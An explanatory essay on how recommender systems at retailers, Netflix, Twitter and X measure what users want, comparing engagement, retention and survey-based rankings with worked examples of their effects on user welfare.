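If you would pay up to $150 for a chair that costs $110, your consumer surplus is $40. Nobody can observe the $150, so economists infer it from how people choose between cheaper and more expensive products, and from how much scrolling and clicking they will do to find a better one. The result is an estimate of how good the purchase looked to the buyer, minus the price and the effort of finding it.

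This leaves out regret. If the chair turns out to be uncomfortable, the $40 stays in the total unless someone adjusts for it. Data on returns and repeat purchases can help with that adjustment, but many people keep a mediocre chair to avoid repacking it. Consumer surplus also counts purchases that buyers wouldn't endorse. If someone has resolved to stop buying lamps but buys one late at night because it was at the top of the page, the purchase still adds to the total, just as it would for someone who needed a lamp.

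It isn't always right to also count saved effort as a benefit. In UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018), the researcher Benbasat says that personalisation makes shoppers more confident in their purchases, but that shoppers without it choose better products more often because they search more thoroughly. If that holds for furniture, some Wayfair customers who saved time may have bought worse furniture than they would have found by searching longer.

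Recommendations can also change what people want, which makes their benefit harder to measure. An Alibaba customer who came for a shirt and left with a fruit bowl may be delighted with it, but she didn't want one an hour earlier. Consumer surplus measures the purchase by what she wanted when she paid. Judging it by what she wanted earlier might give a different answer, and nothing in the method justifies trusting the later preference over the earlier one.

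The welfare estimates also leave out privacy. Korganbekova and Zuber tested a way to recognise unidentified shoppers from their internet addresses and behaviour. In their simulation, it recovered up to 56% of the welfare that shoppers lost when the browser deleted their history. That figure doesn't count the loss to people who choose such a browser because they don't want shops to recognise them.

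Some shoppers may lose from personalised rankings even when average consumer surplus rises, as it did in Donnelly and colleagues' study. An economist interviewed in Simon Business School's *Shopping Online* notes that a shop could steer people away from cheaper products if it predicts that they can afford more. Some shoppers would then pay less and others more.

### Profit as a motive and benefit as an effect

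Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a retailer that cares about profit may still give shoppers most of what they want in order to keep its customers and grow over the long term. In the lamp shop, selling the glass lamp instead of the brass one earns an extra $20 today. Suppose the poorer match makes one customer in ten stop coming back, and a customer who stays is worth $300 in future profit. The expected loss is $30, so the shop does better by putting the brass lamp first.

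That reading of their result is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. A manager who only wanted to raise sales this month would also want to show people things they like. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) supports this simpler explanation. It compares rankings designed to maximise revenue, the number of transactions or consumer welfare, and estimates that each would improve all three outcomes compared with the platform's own ranking. A company can count transactions but has to estimate welfare, so maximising transactions may be a practical way to help shoppers, even if the company doesn't set out to help them.

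Kaye's recommenders learned from what travellers chose, with no instruction to favour profitable hotels, but travellers ended up worse off once the hotels had changed their prices. The ranking that Donnelly and colleagues studied did favour profitable products, and shoppers gained. To tell whether a ranking is good for people, we have to look at its effects on them, including the prices they pay, rather than at what it was designed to favour.

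Wanting to keep customers is also a narrower motive than wanting them to do well. It gives a retailer a reason to avoid the disappointments that drive people away, but much less reason to avoid purchases that customers regret and blame on themselves, because those customers will probably come back.

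## Netflix: from predicting ratings to keeping subscribers

When Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by post, a star rating was its main sign that someone had watched a film, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). The company therefore treated recommendation as the problem of predicting how many stars, from one to five, a person would give a film after watching it. It ran a public competition, the Netflix Prize, to get more accurate predictions. Netflix has since moved on to predicting what people will watch, and then to measures meant to show whether they will stay subscribed.

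### Filling in a table of ratings

Members' ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for every member and a column for every film. Most of the cells are empty, because nobody has rated more than a small part of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps by giving every member and every film a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a member's list with a film's comes as close as possible to the ratings already in the table.

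Suppose each list has two numbers. A member has (0.9, 0.1) and a film has (0.8, 0.3). The system multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results. That gives 0.72 + 0.03, a predicted fit of 0.75. A film with (0.2, 0.9) gets 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so the first film ranks above it. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the ratings. Nobody assigns them meanings, though you could read the first as a taste for action and the second as a taste for romance.

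If the member then watches the first film and her rating converts to 0.95 on the same scale, the prediction was 0.2 too low. One small training step might move her numbers to (0.916, 0.106) and the film's to (0.818, 0.302), which raises the prediction to 0.78. Because the film's numbers have changed, its predicted fit for everyone else changes slightly too, which makes this a form of collaborative filtering. The objective is accurate prediction, as with the supervised models in earlier sections.

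### From stars to viewing

The film a member rates highest may not be the one she wants to watch on a given evening. Suppose she would give five stars to a three-hour documentary about a famine and three stars to a baking show. A system that ranks by predicted stars will list the documentary first every night, even if she keeps putting it off and watches the baking show instead.

Streaming let Netflix log what each member watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations she passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that the company found much better ways to help people choose than focusing on titles with high predicted ratings. It also had little time to help them, since its consumer research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles.

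Netflix also became wary of asking people which recommendations were better. In one case it compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People often thought the list containing the original version of the series was better, but the other list, which leaned more towards popular titles, did better in live tests. One of the two authors compared two rankings of the catalogue made for himself and could not tell which offered him better choices.

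"Better" in those tests meant that members watched more or were less likely to cancel. Someone who preferred the first list might still have been right about which programmes she would be glad to have seen. The tests did show that people's opinions of a list poorly predicted how they would use it.

### Reading a viewing history in order

Standard matrix factorisation does not use the order in which someone watched things. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues explain that this is often good enough at Netflix because people's long-term interests are fairly stable. But some parts of the homepage work better with a sequence model, which predicts the next title in a viewing history. These models grew out of language software that predicts the next word in a sentence.

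In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) built a fairly simple model to study Netflix's recommendations. It keeps a list of numbers for each title but works out each member's numbers afresh from what she has watched. Suppose she watched a film with the numbers (0.8, 0.3) and then one with (0.2, 0.9), and the model has learned to give the more recent film three times as much weight. The weighted average is (0.35, 0.75), and the predicted fit is about 0.75 for another film like the second and 0.51 for another like the first. If she had watched them in the opposite order, the average would be (0.65, 0.45) and a film like the first would have the higher predicted fit. The paper's model also passes the numbers through small neural networks before and after averaging them.

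Zielnicki and colleagues call the result the user's "current preference state". It is an estimate of the user's own preferences. The software stores a summary of what she tends to choose, much as a waiter might remember that a regular customer usually orders fish.

Netflix has since tested a ranker built on a large language model, described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026). A program first writes out the member's history as text, with titles, viewing times and ratings. To save money, engineers cut this text from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 1,700. They kept long plays and thumbs-up ratings, compressed binges, and left out very short plays, which improved the ranking too little to justify their cost. A film that someone gave up on after two minutes may therefore be missing from the history the model uses.

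### Measures that stand in for staying

Netflix wants its recommendations to keep people subscribed, but subscriptions are hard to use as a training signal. A member makes dozens of choices in a month and then either renews or doesn't, so Netflix can learn very little from a renewal about whether any one recommendation was good.

Effects on retention are hard to detect, even in an A/B test. If half of the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs roughly two million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, because smaller groups often differ by that much by chance. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe tests that ran for two to six months, far longer than the seven days Kwai used. Even so, they saw more changes increase viewing than measurably improve retention. Because increases in viewing correlated strongly with better retention, they used both as measures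 of success.

Viewing time is a crude stand-in for retention. One recommendation might lead to a two-hour film and another to a series with 60 hour-long episodes. Counting hours gives the series far too much credit, but counting the different titles people start probably gives it too little.

By 2024 Netflix engineers were combining several kinds of behaviour into what they call a proxy reward. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a member who plays a recommended series, finishes it and rates it thumbs-up, each of which can add to the reward. Finishing a series may take weeks, so another model predicts whether she will finish it, which lets the recommender learn from her choice sooner. The engineers report that a model can earn higher proxy rewards on past data but then do worse with real members. When that happens,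 they revise the reward.

The language-model ranker's training uses the rewards as weights. Suppose the log shows that a member half-watched a thriller one evening and, on another, discovered a documentary series that brought her back the next day. If the thriller gets a weight of 0.2 and the documentary a weight of 2, the same mistake counts ten times as much in training when it concerns the documentary. Li and colleagues give more weight to viewing that tends to bring people back, lead them across more of the catalogue, or keep them watching over time. They also use weights to balance films, series, games, live events and podcasts to meet business requirements. A game may therefore appear on someone's homepage partly because Netflix wants more people to see its games.

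When in use, the ranker scores every title in a single pass and doesn't predict what the member might do next month. Any tilt towards longer-term results comes from the weights Netflix attached to past viewing. The ranker's first large test ran for four weeks on about 10% of Netflix's traffic and raised the company's core measure by 0.006%, which would take a measure of 90% to 90.0054%. The increase was statistically significant, but hardly any member could have noticed it.

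Keen viewers watch a lot and also tend to stay subscribed, so viewing and retention go together even if persuading someone to watch an extra episode does nothing to keep her. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, warn that a change can raise a stand-in such as viewing without raising the outcome the company wants, even when the two are strongly correlated. They used 123 past A/B tests at Netflix to estimate what would have happened under different rules for deciding which changes to launch. They picked the winners using one part of each test's data and measured the gains on another, so that lucky results wouldn't make a rule look better than it was. A new rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main measure by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

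In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), Chou proposes using both kinds of evidence:

blended result = a × effect on the stand-in + (1 − a) × effect on retention

The weight a depends on the size of the test and the quality of the stand-in. Suppose a change raises viewing by 0.4 and lowers retention by 0.1, in made-up units. In a small test, where the retention figure is mostly noise, a might be 0.7. The blended result is 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25, which favours launching the change. In a very large test, a might be 0.1, which gives 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 and counts against launching. Most changes to recommendations affect retention too little for ordinary tests to detect, so Netflix has to rely on viewing and similar measures.

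### How much viewing the recommender adds

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed. Members wouldn't necessarily watch 80% less without it. Zielnicki and colleagues tried to estimate how much less they would watch, using records of two million American members and about 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025.

In their model, a member chooses one title each day or watches nothing. Each title gets a score for how well it suits her history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The size of the bonus depends on where the title appeared on the page. Netflix tends to recommend titles to people who already like that kind of title, so it's hard to separate the bonus from the person's taste. To separate them, the researchers used small variations in who saw what, which arise because Netflix recommends some titles at random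 to learn from the results. They then checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some categories more and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

The researchers then simulated replacing the current recommender with simpler ones. Engagement here is the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it would be 0.5 if two titles split all viewing equally and 0.1 if ten did.

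| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Even with random recommendations, members would keep about 84% of their engagement, because they could still search and the simulation left the row of half-finished programmes unchanged. This fits the evidence from Amazon and Alibaba that people find much of what they want in other ways when recommendations get worse. The true losses might be larger than these estimates, because the simulated members trust random suggestions as much as the current ones. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the 4% doesn't measure exactly how much Netflix's recommendations have improved since 2015.

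When Netflix recommends a title to people, they watch it more than average members would without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues split that difference into three parts. Selection (51.3%) is the part due to these people being more likely to watch the title anyway. Exposure (6.8%) is the increase a recommendation would produce for any member. Targeting (41.9%) is the additional increase it produces for the people Netflix chose.

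Suppose one in 1,000 average members would watch a certain film on a given day without a recommendation. The study found that recommending a title to an average member roughly triples the chance that she watches it, so about three would watch the film if it were recommended. If those two extra viewers are 6.8% of the difference, the whole difference is about 29 viewers. Among 1,000 members whom Netflix picked for the film, about 16 would watch it without a recommendation and about 30 with one. Roughly half of the viewing in this group would have happened anyway, but the recommendation adds about 14 viewers, compared with two among average members.

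Netflix's recommender is good at finding people whose behaviour a recommendation will change, but this doesn't show whether the change is good for them. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users. Their bonus combines several effects of a recommendation, such as telling someone that a film exists or signalling that she will probably like it, and these have different implications for her welfare. They do say that higher retention should reflect greater welfare. The retail studies could use prices to estimate what a purchase was worth to the buyer, but this doesn't work for Netflix because a member pays nothing extra for any particular film.

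Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. This makes their caution about welfare notable, since a large estimate of the benefit to users would have suited the company.

### Which titles gain from better recommendations

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the effects of improving the recommender. It reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. All six authors worked at Netflix during the project.

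The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and mainly towards the next 45%. Recommendations of the least popular half barely changed. A plausible explanation is that Netflix already knows who likes its biggest hits, while very obscure titles have too few viewers to learn from. A moderately popular Danish thriller has enough viewers for a better model to work out who else would enjoy it. Previously, Netflix would have recommended some of those people a hit that didn't interest them, and they would have watched nothing.

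Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person watched rose by 1.2%. People also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least 45 minutes or to the end. These are better signs of satisfaction than hours alone, because people press thumbs-up to say they liked a programme.

However, the average title people watched didn't suit them better. The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that lasted at least half an hour. Aridor and colleagues think this is probably because better recommendations led people to watch additional titles, and each additional title tends to suit them less well. Suppose a member used to watch ten programmes a month and liked seven. If she now watches twelve and likes eight, she has found one more programme that she likes and one more that she doesn't. Whether she is better off depends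 on what she would otherwise have done with that time, which nobody measured.

### Whether each person's viewing narrows

An audience's listening can become more varied overall even as each person listens to fewer things. Suppose ten people all split their time equally between the same two podcasts, one about news and one about comedy. Personalised recommendations then lead each person to listen only to a single favourite, different from everyone else's. Concentration across the audience falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so its listening looks much more varied, although each person now listens to one podcast instead of two.

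A 2020 podcast experiment at Spotify by Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with ones that were the same for everybody in a group. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personalisation can increase engagement and spread consumption across more products. That finding is about the audience as a whole, and each listener's range could have either widened or narrowed. Netflix's own experiment provides a little more information about individuals, since members each watched 1.2% more titles on average. But a person who adds a sixth crime drama to her usual five has watched more titles without broadening her taste much.

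In another 2020 study of Spotify, Anderson and colleagues examined the link between varied listening and satisfaction. Zielnicki and colleagues rely on this study when they treat variety as important for long-run satisfaction. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Aridor similarly says that, in research from other streaming platforms, more diverse consumption correlates strongly with good long-run outcomes for customers.

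A correlation doesn't show that pushing people towards variety will make them happier. Curious people may both listen more widely and get more out of a music service, in which case recommending heavy metal to a devoted jazz fan won't have the same effect. Chou and colleagues identified the same problem with viewing and retention, and it also applies to Netflix's newer rewards for exploring the catalogue. The two Spotify findings don't conflict, because personalisation could make listening more varied across the whole audience and still give an individual less of the variety that goes with satisfaction.

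### Whether a subscription aligns the company with its users

Netflix can argue that its interests largely coincide with its members' interests. In 2015 its revenue came only from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel. An unhappy member would stop paying, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reasoned that maximising revenue through changes to the product was "fairly equivalent to maximizing the value that our members derive from our service." Steck and colleagues likewise describe members' satisfaction as closely tied to how likely they are to stay.

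This argument has some merit. A shop can profit from a sale that the buyer regrets, but a subscription service earns nothing extra when a misleading picture tricks a member into starting a bad film, and she may leave if it happens often enough. The argument depends on the business model, though, because a service that also sells advertising can earn more from an extra hour of viewing even if that hour does nothing for the member.

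Even with no advertising, retention only shows whether the service seems worth its price. Suppose it costs $15 a month. Ten members value it at $40 each, and an eleventh values it at $14 and is about to cancel. A change to the recommendations lowers the value to $30 for each of the ten and raises it to $16 for the eleventh. Nobody cancels, so retention improves, but the members together lose $98 of value a month. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt partly anticipate this by noting that contented members also matter because they recommend Netflix to friends. But they had no reliable way to measure that effect in an A/B test, so Netflix still chose changes based on retention and viewing.

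Inertia also weakens the link between staying and being satisfied. People may keep paying because they forget about the charge or don't get round to cancelling. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt put monthly losses in the low single digits and say that much of this came from failed payments rather than decisions to cancel. If 2% of members leave each month and half of those have a failed payment, only one member in a hundred chooses to leave. That might mean nearly everyone is happy, or that many people rarely think about their subscription. Inertia should affect both groups in an A/B test about equally, so a difference in retention is still informative, but Netflix learns little from it about members who wouldn't have reconsidered their subscription either way.

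Some services try to build habits on purpose. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify based on the idea that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form "listening habits" with particular podcasts, albums or playlists. One model predicts whether someone will briefly try an item, and another predicts how strong a habit she will form with it. Returning to a podcast every week is better evidence that someone enjoys it than one click. But return visits alone don't show whether she still enjoys it, because a habit can outlast the enjoyment that started it, as when someone checks the news every few minutes and feels worse each time.

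Retention can also be wrong in the other direction. A member who cancels because she has joined a choir and no longer has time for television counts as a loss, though her life may well have improved. Another member who stays up until two most nights watching a series he no longer enjoys counts as a success as long as he keeps paying. A thumbs-down from him would help, but as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, not everyone rates what they finish. Netflix has to predict the missing ratings from what those members watched.

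## Twitter: what people click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, researchers showed users of Twitter (now X) tweets from their own timelines and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's personalised timeline ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In April 2023 it used predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this timeline than with one that showed the newest tweets first. If behaviour reveals what people want, these results show that they wanted the ranked timeline.

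### Twenty tweets per person

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's personalised timeline and covered the page so that she couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts she followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked her about each tweet's politics and emotional tone, how it made her feel, and whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

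They needed the chronological set because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so only a difference between the two sets is evidence about Twitter's system. Even if the system shows her angrier tweets, it might do so because she likes them best. The last survey question tests that possibility.

The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological timeline.

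| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked timeline would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one, but users would prefer it to only about 52% of them. Among political tweets, users would prefer the average ranked tweet to 43% of the chronological ones.

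The ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but somewhat less among political tweets. The tweets it picked were more partisan and more hostile towards the author's political opponents (0.24 each). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and a little better about their own (by 0.08).

People felt more of every emotion the survey covered when they saw the ranked timeline. Anger rose, and so did happiness, by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had expected people to be happier and less angry, since companies tend to keep the versions of a feed that bring people back.

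The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The study also measured feelings right after a single tweet. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between parties over periods of two weeks to three months. The chronological timeline reflects Twitter's earlier recommendations as well as people's own choices, because those recommendations influenced whom they followed.

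### Ranking by survey answers

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person out of the same twenty or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see others like it, then selected the ten tweets with the highest scores. They broke ties at random, so someone who said yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to six got the seven plus a random three of the six.

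This timeline gives people more of what they say they want because it was built to, so that result isn't evidence of anything. But comparing it with Twitter's ranking shows how the content changes. The new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and its political tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats and roughly as many Democrats insulting Republicans. People's feelings about the two parties after reading these tweets were not significantly different from their feelings after reading the tweets Twitter's ranking chose.

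Milli and colleagues tried a small change that largely avoided this. When a reader had given several tweets the same score, they put those without political hostility first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without giving readers more from their own side. The selection was also no worse by readers' own ratings, because the change only affected tweets they had rated equally.

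Both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets, far fewer than Twitter could have searched, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected half of the twenty. A reader might welcome courteous tweets from her opponents, but there may not have been any in her twenty.

A company may worry that following survey answers would lose it money, since advertising revenue depends on how much time people spend on the platform. The evidence is limited but fairly encouraging. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

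### Arguing as a form of engagement

The system learns from what people do, yet it shows them political tweets they don't want, possibly because people often reply to things they dislike.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked the users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring or personal security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

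The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own (0.30). But the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

People's likes and reposts were in line with their values, but their replies had almost no correlation with them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet the ranking code Twitter published in March 2023 gave replies great weight. Epstein and colleagues put the weight of a predicted reply at up to 27 times that of a predicted like. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* puts a reply at 27 retweets, or 54 likes, based on a file published with the code. By either estimate, a reply telling an author he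 was wrong boosted his post far more than a like.

Suppose a woman sees a post she finds cruel and replies to say so. The system records the reply, predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and ranks them higher. She argues with some of those too. A record of her replies and a large weight on replying are enough to produce this pattern, though she may feel that something is goading her on purpose.

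The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Epstein and colleagues analysed 961 engagements from 149 people, and only 6.8% of them, or about 65, were replies. They say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

### What X ranks by in 2026

X has since replaced the system that both studies examined. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, Musk said in January 2026 that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November. X (2026) describes the new system in notes released with its code in May. A transformer based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post. The system combines these probabilities into a weighted sum, with positive weights for actions such as liking and reposting, and negative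 weights for blocking or muting the author or reporting the post. The notes don't include the sizes of the weights, but an invented set might be 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block.

| Post | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| Political jibe | 4% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.24 |

The jibe ranks first, although readers are four times as likely to block its author as the photo's. If X doubled the penalty for a block to −100, the photo would score 0.10 and the jibe 0.04, so the photo would rank first. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but the ranking still depends on which actions X counts and how much weight it gives each.

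Tapping "not interested" or muting someone is much closer to a stated preference than lingering on a post is, so X's list includes some of what users say they don't want. It has no action that means only "show me more of these". People may like a post because they want more of the same, but they may also do it to congratulate a friend.

In August 2026 X published much more of its code. It had already let outside researchers train and run the scoring system, ETV Bharat reported in *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said the company wanted people to criticise the code and would listen, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. But reading the code may not show much about what the feed favours, because a trained model now does most of the selecting. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*,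 calls the published code less transparent than one might at first assume. An audit like the 2023 one avoids this problem because it needs only people's feeds and their answers. The two studies described above collected their data before the ranking changed, so their figures may not hold now.

X has also kept changing what it measures. In October 2026 Musk announced models that would better predict how long people look at posts and which ones they read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much these predictions will count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. Reading to the end is probably a better sign of interest than an angry reply, though a heated argument can also keep people reading.

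Soon afterwards Musk apologised for a run of poor videos in people's feeds. According to Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste*, the iPhone app had been counting video viewing time twice, so a four-second pause would count as eight seconds. If that is right, videos filled the feed even though users hadn't come to like them more and nobody at X had decided to promote them.

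### A reader with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform run only to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it measures their happiness by how long they stay. A company can therefore harm its users even if it cares more about them than about advertising.

In their model each user has two selves. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive self and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self gets value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it still wants more with probability q. Each post also takes her away from whatever else she could have been doing, which is worth 1.

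The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep her scrolling, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. If the pull of a post has nothing to do with whether she has had enough, then:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose that each post is worth 1.5 to her while she still wants posts, that q is 0.9, and that p is 0.5. She wants ten posts and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. She then scrolls through one more and loses 1. The session is 11 posts long and leaves her 4 better off.

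The platform now finds posts that are harder to look away from, and p rises to 0.8. She still wants ten posts but scrolls through four more. The session grows to 14 posts, while her benefit falls to 1. An A/B test would record a 27% rise in engagement.

The platform could instead have found posts that hold her interest for longer. If q rises to about 0.923 and p stays at 0.5, she wants 13 posts and scrolls through one more:

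| Posts | Wanted | Unwanted | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to look away from | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

The last two sessions are equally long, so the platform can't tell from their length that one is worth more than five times as much to her as the other. Engagement and benefit rise together when a change mainly adds posts that the deliberate self wants. With these numbers, a wanted post adds 0.5 to her benefit and an unwanted one subtracts 1, so she is better off if the change adds more than two wanted posts for every unwanted one. Without an impulsive self, longer sessions would always mean happier users.

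The platform can also miss an improvement. If each post becomes worth 1.8 to her and nothing else changes, her benefit rises from 4 to 7, but her session stays at 11 posts.

The model could explain why some heavy users suddenly quit. As p rises further, her sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, where she reads 15 posts and gains nothing. Beyond that point, the deliberate self expects each visit to leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. Until then, the platform's figures would have shown her engagement rising steadily.

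A feed can still contain some tempting posts. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some posts to chips and others to salad, and a host can safely keep refilling the salad. A platform needs some information besides behaviour to tell the two apart, and even a little can help. Asking users the question from the Twitter audit is one way to get it.

### Writers who adapt and readers with alternatives

Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking also affects what people write, which a single-day comparison can't measure. Suppose, for example, that half of all writers write good posts, worth 3 to a reader, and the other half write dull ones, worth 1. Good posts get more replies. A feed that picks posts at random gives readers an average of 2, and one that ranks by replies gives them 3.

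Then the writers discover that adding an insult to a post doubles its replies and lowers its value by 2.5. The reply ranking now puts a good post with an insult first, and that post is worth 0.5. Ranking by engagement is now worse for readers than the random feed, where they still get 2 because insults don't gain writers extra readers and nobody adds them.

This depends on writers caring mainly about their audience and on insults doing a lot of damage. If an insult lowered a post's value by only 0.5, the reply ranking would still give readers 2.5. That ranking would also do better if enough readers left in disgust and the company noticed why.

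A company can learn more about what people value by giving them a real alternative. For example, a page might show two posts, of which each reader opens at most one. If both are popular political quarrels, 62% of readers open one. If the page showed only the first quarrel, 60% would open it. The second adds little because people who don't want the first rarely want the second. If the company replaces the second quarrel with a riskier choice, a long article about moths, 57% open the remaining quarrel and 4% open the article, so engagement falls by only one percentage point.

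In return, the company learns that about three readers in a hundred prefer a post about moths to a quarrel they would otherwise have opened. If the page had shown two quarrels, the company would have recorded these readers as people who like quarrels. It loses few readers only if the popular posts are close substitutes, since replacing a post with its own separate audience would lose more. A better selection of posts improves the evidence from people's choices, but people can still choose on impulse, so those choices aren't the same as considered judgements.

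### Which preferences count

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person actually wants what her deliberate self wants. One could object that her impulsive self is just as much a part of her, and that she might find a feed chosen entirely by her deliberate self rather dull.

One reason to trust people's choices over their survey answers is that choices require giving something up. A reader who spends ten minutes on a thread could have used that time for something else, while ticking "no" in a survey takes almost no effort and may reflect the person she would like to be. But some choices on X match people's stated values better than others. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, reposts had a correlation of 0.41 with Democrats' stated values and 0.28 with Republicans', and replies had almost none. A company that wants to respect users' choices therefore still has to decide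 which ones, and it does so whenever it sets the weight of a reply.

The audit's survey question called for a quick verdict on one tweet. A Democrat who says no to a Republican's tweet may have thought about what she wants from Twitter, or she may just be annoyed. The evidence is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues found that it increased how much people saw from their own political group. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case asking them to think harder wouldn't stop them.

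When people say they didn't really want to spend the evening scrolling, "want" seems closest to meaning what they would want after thinking it over, with time and the relevant facts. Nobody can log that. A questionnaire about a user's general values gets a little closer to it than her clicks do, but it is little help in choosing particular posts. Someone who values caring above everything else may still want to read about a war, and a feed that showed her only kindness would not serve her well.

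Khosrowi and Beck complain that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Their complaint applies well here, and better prediction won't resolve it. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani describe the training objective of these models as accuracy, and engineers could train an accurate model of replies, of survey answers or of regrets a week later, but somebody would still have to say which of them the feed should follow, and why. A feed can also change what people want, so even a considered answer may become outdated.

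The usual reply is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. An adult who spends her evenings arguing with strangers may think it worthwhile, or even feel a duty to answer lies. If X decides that she doesn't really want to, it replaces her judgement with its own, while perhaps knowing very little about her reasons. Economists' habit of trusting people's choices gives her some protection against experts who think they know better.

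This is a good objection to a company that guesses what she would want on reflection without asking her. It is a weaker objection to using her survey answers, because those are her own judgements and she can change them. Ranking by engagement doesn't leave her alone to choose either, since she didn't pick the weight on replies and may not know that correcting someone brings her more posts to correct.

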